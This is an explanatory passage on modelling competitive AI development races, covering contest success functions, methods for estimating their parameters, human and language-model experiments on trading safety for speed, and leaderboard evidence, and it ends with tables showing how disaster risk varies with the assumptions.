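| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any |

The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the pattern matters. When the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, even a short period of secrecy prevents it. At every lag, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to race, so prompt disclosure makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

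Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag by reporting on internal models. In their analysis, though, an undeployed model creates neither profit nor danger. If internal use is itself risky, a secret race would endanger everyone before anybody outside could see it.

Disclosure has a less straightforward effect in *Racing to Ruin*, where Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never start again. Each firm would then like its rival to stop first, and if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until a disaster is certain. Very fast news prevents this when both firms are known to be rational. But if a firm suspects that its rival might never stop, somewhat faster news can do harm, because neither firm wants to stop without proof and each loses less by waiting for it. A modeller studying transparency therefore has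 to decide whether to treat a pause as reversible.

### Which questions need a continuing race

A single win probability is enough when one deployment decides the outcome and each developer makes one lasting choice beforehand. It can't show whether a threat of retaliation would keep developers cautious, how quickly they must detect cheating, or whether a temporary pause would change what a rival does next. Answering those questions requires a model in which developers observe and respond to each other. If profits earned during the race are large compared with the final prize, the model must include them too.

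A model needs dates to address how long a race lasts, but it does not necessarily need repeated choices. In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses its research share once, and the model then calculates when the laboratory arrives and how much danger builds up on the way. An illustrative calibration with three laboratories assumes, based on a scenario, that competition takes them through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research shares lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. Despite the assumed starting figures, the comparison shows that the extra time can account for most of the benefit of restraint, because safety research continues while capabilities grow more slowly.

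In the continuing race in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a firm can slow down but can't spend more on safety. The single contest is therefore more useful for studying how a laboratory should divide its budget, unless the continuing race is changed so that the firms' spending moves the threshold.

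## Setting the parameters from evidence

To get a risk figure from a race model, a modeller has to choose values for decisiveness (m), the effect of resources on capability effort, how much safety a developer loses by speeding up, and enmity (e).

What laboratories spend looks like an obvious source, since it is easier to observe than any of these. In the race between two equal developers with the ratio form and a safety probability of 1 − r, an equilibrium share of r implies

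m·e = 2r/(1 − r)

If both developers put 90% of their resources into capabilities, the product of m and enmity is 18. That could mean an m of 18 and an enmity of 1, or an m of 36 and an enmity of 0.5. The product also depends on the safety formula. If safety falls slowly at first, as (1 − r)^0.1, the same 90% implies a product of only 1.8. Spending data can therefore be used to check a model whose other parameters come from other evidence, but they aren't enough to set every parameter.

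### Fitting the formula to win records

Researchers can estimate m directly if similar contests happen many times and they can observe each contestant's effort. In the ratio form, the logarithm of contestant 1's odds of winning is m·ln(x₁/x₂), so m is the slope in a logistic regression of wins on the logarithm of the effort ratio. In the logistic form, the regression uses the difference x₁ − x₂ instead.

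Suppose one side makes twice the effort of the other in 100 races and wins 70 of them. The estimate of m is ln(70/30)/ln 2, or 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.8. If it instead wins 7 of 10 races, the estimate is the same, but the interval runs from below zero to above 3.

The method fails with data from only one race. The best estimate of m is infinite if the side with more effort wins, because a higher m always fits better, and zero if that side loses. A single result is also weak evidence about m. A side with twice the effort wins 67% of the time when m is 1 and 89% when m is 3, so one win by that side raises the odds that m is 3 rather than 1 by only a third.

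Jia and colleagues describe a related requirement for estimating contestants' strengths, called the Ford condition. For every way of dividing the contestants into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. Otherwise, raising the unbeaten group's estimated strengths always improves the fit, no matter how high they already are. Two developers that race once can't meet this condition, because the loser has never beaten the winner.

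They also list standards for a good data set, most of them from the economist Uwe Sunde. Each contest should have two sides, preferably individuals rather than teams, who know the prize and each other's characteristics beforehand. No long-term effects should carry over from one contest to the next. A race between AI laboratories meets almost none of these standards.

Effort is also hard to measure, because outsiders rarely see it. Researchers have used casualties to measure effort in civil wars and troop numbers in other conflicts, but neither captures morale, intelligence or logistics. Computing power could similarly stand in for an AI laboratory's effort, but it leaves out the quality of the laboratory's ideas. Random errors in such a measure usually pull the estimate of m towards zero, which would make a race look safer than it is.

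Spending data also mix two of the four quantities, m and the relation between spending and effort. If effort is the square root of spending and m is 2, doubling spending doubles a developer's odds, as it would if effort were proportional to spending and m were 1. A modeller who works in money throughout can use the combined figure, but shouldn't apply it to a different measure of effort.

Contestants also change their effort in response to how the contest is going. In a study of professional basketball, Jia excluded every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players. He also excluded games after 31 March, when some teams had nothing left to play for. AI laboratories react to each other's progress too, but researchers can't exclude the part of an AI race in which this happens.

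The usual remedy is to find something that changes effort and affects the outcome only through effort. Some studies of conflict use rainfall this way. Shipping accidents that each delayed only one laboratory's chips might also work, if enough of them occurred.

Even good data may not tell a modeller which formula to use. Jia and colleagues report that a 1965 comparison found the normal form considerably better than the logistic at predicting three data sets, while a 1966 comparison found the logistic more accurate in all six of its data sets. A later survey concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistic amount of data.

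The ratio and logistic forms are easier to tell apart when contests differ greatly in scale. In the earlier comparison, doubling both efforts left the leader's chance at 60% under the ratio form but raised it to 69% under the logistic form. A standard test would still need more than 200 races at the larger scale to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### Laboratory contests

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by setting the winning rule themselves and recording what each player spends. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2014) review such experiments in *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments*. They cover Tullock contests, all-pay auctions (which use the deterministic rule) and rank-order tournaments (which usually add luck to effort).

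In Millner and Pratt's eight-dollar contest, described earlier, theory predicts that each player spends two dollars when m is 1. In an all-pay auction for the same prize, it predicts that each player picks an amount at random between zero and eight dollars, and spends four on average. Making the higher spender certain to win should therefore double average spending.

People tend to spend more than the equilibrium amount in Tullock contests and in all-pay auctions with more than two players, but not always in all-pay auctions with two. With two players, switching from a Tullock contest to an all-pay auction may therefore raise spending by less than theory predicts, because spending in the Tullock contest is already above equilibrium. Players' choices also vary more widely than they would in equilibrium.

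Millner and Pratt's results also show how badly a modeller could go wrong by inferring m from behaviour. Putting the players' average spending into the equilibrium formula gives an m of 1.12 when the true value was 1, and only 1.67 when it was 3. The first result could equally mean that m was 1 and players valued the prize at 8.96 dollars. The formula fails when m is 3, but an outsider who didn't know m would have no warning of this.

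### People in a race with a certain winner

None of those contests lets a player trade safety for speed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied that trade-off with pairs of people recruited online, and 340 people completed the experiment. The pairs played the game described earlier, choosing Safe or Unsafe development in each round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

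The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player's risk was that maximum multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned.

The experiment is about behaviour near a jump in the chance of winning, because the leader was certain to win the prize and only the end date was random. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie, share the prize of 100 and earn 59 each. The table gives a player's expected earnings from choosing Unsafe once instead. In the last column, a lottery replaces the rule that the leader wins, and it applies the ratio form to progress, with m = 1.

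| Maximum risk | Leader wins for certain | Lottery, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.2 | 61.1 |
| 60% | 103.0 | 58.0 |
| 90% | 99.4 | 56.1 |

Under the actual rule, one Unsafe choice raises expected earnings by at least 40 whatever the risk, but in the lottery it raises them only when the maximum risk is 10%.

That may help explain why the main prediction failed. Domingos and Han had preregistered the hypothesis that players would be safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. In the 10% group, which they added later, the figure was 64%. This difference is statistically significant, but 69% of the players in that group were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group, so the groups differed in more than risk.

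The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis. In one regression, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, with a p-value of 0.048. Without a control for the player's first choice, the p-value was 0.113. These estimates apply only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. If a player had just chosen Unsafe, the combined estimates suggest that players further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

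The response to the rival is better supported. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were higher after a round in which only the rival chose Unsafe than after one in which both players chose Safe, by about 80% in a level race. Domingos and Han warn against reading this as cause and effect, since each choice depends on the whole history of the game.

Under these payoffs, some players could also earn more by losing. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who also chooses Unsafe in all nine rounds ties and expects to earn only 6.8, because of the setback. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe otherwise finishes just behind, faces no risk and keeps 16.6.

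We can't estimate m from these results, because the experimenters fixed the rule. To test the smooth models, an experiment could keep the same choices, award the prize by lottery, and give different groups different values of m. It would also need a disaster that hurts both players.

### Language models in the same game

A modeller might hope to run such an experiment on language models, which are cheaper than human players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game against copies of themselves and compared them with the human players. The table shows how often some of them chose Unsafe in the first five rounds, and what best predicted their next choice.

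| Players | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in progress |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| Humans | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Level of risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk |

GPT-5.4-nano nearly matches the human average but reacts differently. The human players also varied far more than copies of any one model. An average from language models would therefore depend mostly on which model the experimenter picked.

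A parameter value estimated from models' choices would also depend on their instructions. In the models that Pham and colleagues tested with a range of personas, moving from the most cautious persona to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

They also tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and an expected payoff 17% of the time. Larger models may do much better, so these figures shouldn't be generalised to them. A modeller who uses simulated players would still have to run this kind of check first.

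In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano without a persona chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, as if falling behind made it take more risks. With the more risk-seeking personas, leaders chose Unsafe more often than players in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect a selection effect, because choosing Unsafe puts players in the lead. The same problem affects any attempt to learn from real laboratories whether the leader or the laggard is more careless.

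### The cost of speed and the value of second place

Scientists who race to publish first provide field evidence. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who work out the structures of proteins, using a public database that records objective measures of each structure's quality. They found that the most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and that teams finished these structures faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among researchers with less need to publish first.

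The evidence from protein structures supports the assumption that competition makes people trade quality for speed. It doesn't give the slope of the safety probability s, because later work can correct a rough protein structure, whereas s is the chance of avoiding a disaster. To estimate the slope for AI, a modeller would have to rely on smaller failures, such as security incidents, and on experts' judgement of how these relate to disasters.

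In *Scooped!* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams that came second lost some citations and some chances to publish in leading journals, but still got part of the credit. If a team cared only about credit and kept four fifths of it after losing, its b would be 0.8 and its enmity 0.2. For an AI developer, enmity also includes what it thinks its rival would do with the technology, which citation counts cannot measure.

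One could estimate b by asking developers what chance of succeeding safely themselves, with disaster otherwise, they would consider exactly as good as a rival's certain safe success. That chance equals b because a developer's own safe success is worth 1 and disaster 0. If a developer would accept a 70% chance but no less, b is 0.7 and the developer's enmity, 1 − b, is 0.3.

However, answers to such questions may not predict behaviour. Domingos and Han had their players choose between gambles for real money before the race, and these choices barely correlated with how often the players later chose Unsafe. The gambles measured attitudes to risk, not enmity, but a modeller should still test several values of e around the one that developers' answers suggest.

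### What leaderboards can show

A single race has only one outcome, but AI companies release new models every few months, so a record of which company is ahead might serve as a series of repeated contests. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, analysed ratings from LM Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026.

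The field became more crowded from July 2024, as the gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53% and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. Developers also tended to improve more in categories, such as mathematics or coding, where they were further behind the best rival. For every extra 10 points a developer was behind in a category, its next release tended to gain 4.8 points more there.

Raman and colleagues assume that a model's chance of winning a comparison depends on the difference in capability, and one version of their formula is the logistic form. But we can't estimate decisiveness from a rating, because the usual Elo scale fixes it in advance by defining a 400-point lead as one that multiplies a model's odds of winning a vote by ten. The votes also measure which answer users prefer, not how much extra spending would raise a company's chance of being first to build a transformative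 system.

Frequent changes in the lead could mean that luck matters a great deal or that the developers are closely matched, so counting them doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Each row of the table describes a race that the stronger developer wins 60% of the time, with the ratio form, an enmity of 1 and a safety probability of 1 − r.

| Decisiveness m | Resources, stronger to weaker | Risk of disaster |
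|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 to 1 | 32% |
| 4 | 1.27 to 1 | 65% |
| 10 | 1.12 to 1 | 82% |

In a run of 12 independent contests, the winner would change about five times in each of these cases. An observer would therefore need to know the developers' resources, as well as the changes of lead, to tell a 32% risk from an 82% risk. Even then, staggered release dates can produce changes of lead by themselves, since a company often tops the rankings just after a launch and loses the top place when its rival launches next.

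Leaderboard data are more useful for judging how evenly matched developers are and how much second place is worth. Raman and colleagues also looked at OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers sharing its traffic, which gives more weight to large shares, grew by a factor of 2.7. This suggests that developers now lose less business by being slightly behind, at least among OpenRouter's customers. Whether that lowers the risk depends on whether systems deployed after the first add dangers of their own.

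### Reporting results over a range

Since the evidence doesn't settle m or the formula, a modeller should solve the race for many values of m under both the ratio and the logistic form. The same m means different things in the two, so it is better to start from a chance of winning that experts can judge:

1. Choose two efforts for comparison, such as a developer that puts its whole budget into capabilities and an equal rival that puts in half.
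2. Ask experts how likely the first developer is to deploy first, and take a range wide enough to cover their disagreement.
3. Convert each chance f into a value of m. With L = ln(f/(1 − f)), m is L/ln(x₁/x₂) in the ratio form and L/(x₁ − x₂) in the logistic form.
4. Solve the game for each m and several values of enmity, and check that no large change of share would benefit either developer.
5. Repeat the exercise with a different pair of efforts and a different safety formula.

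The next table does this for two equal developers with a budget of 1 each and a safety probability of 1 − r. The first column is the chance that a developer using its whole budget beats one using half.

| Chance of winning | Risk, ratio, e = 1 | Risk, logistic, e = 1 | Risk, ratio, e = 0.5 | Risk, logistic, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| 75% | 44% | 9% | 28% | 0% |
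| 90% | 61% | 54% | 44% | 9% |
| 95% | 68% | 66% | 52% | 32% |
| 99% | 77% | 78% | 62% | 56% |

At an enmity of 1, the choice of formula hardly affects the risk if experts think the chance is 95% or more. At 75%, it changes the risk from 44% to 9%, so reporting only one of these figures would mislead the reader. The ratio form with a constant added to each effort is also worth trying, since the constant makes small efforts less effective.

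Conclusions about policy should also be checked under both formulas. Halving enmity lowers the risk in every row where it is above zero, whichever formula is used, although the size of the benefit varies. Doubling both developers' budgets, as shown earlier, changes the risk only under the logistic form, where it raises the risk from 9% to 54% at a 75% chance and an enmity of 1. When the formulas disagree like this, a modeller should report both results and the value of m at which the policy starts to matter.
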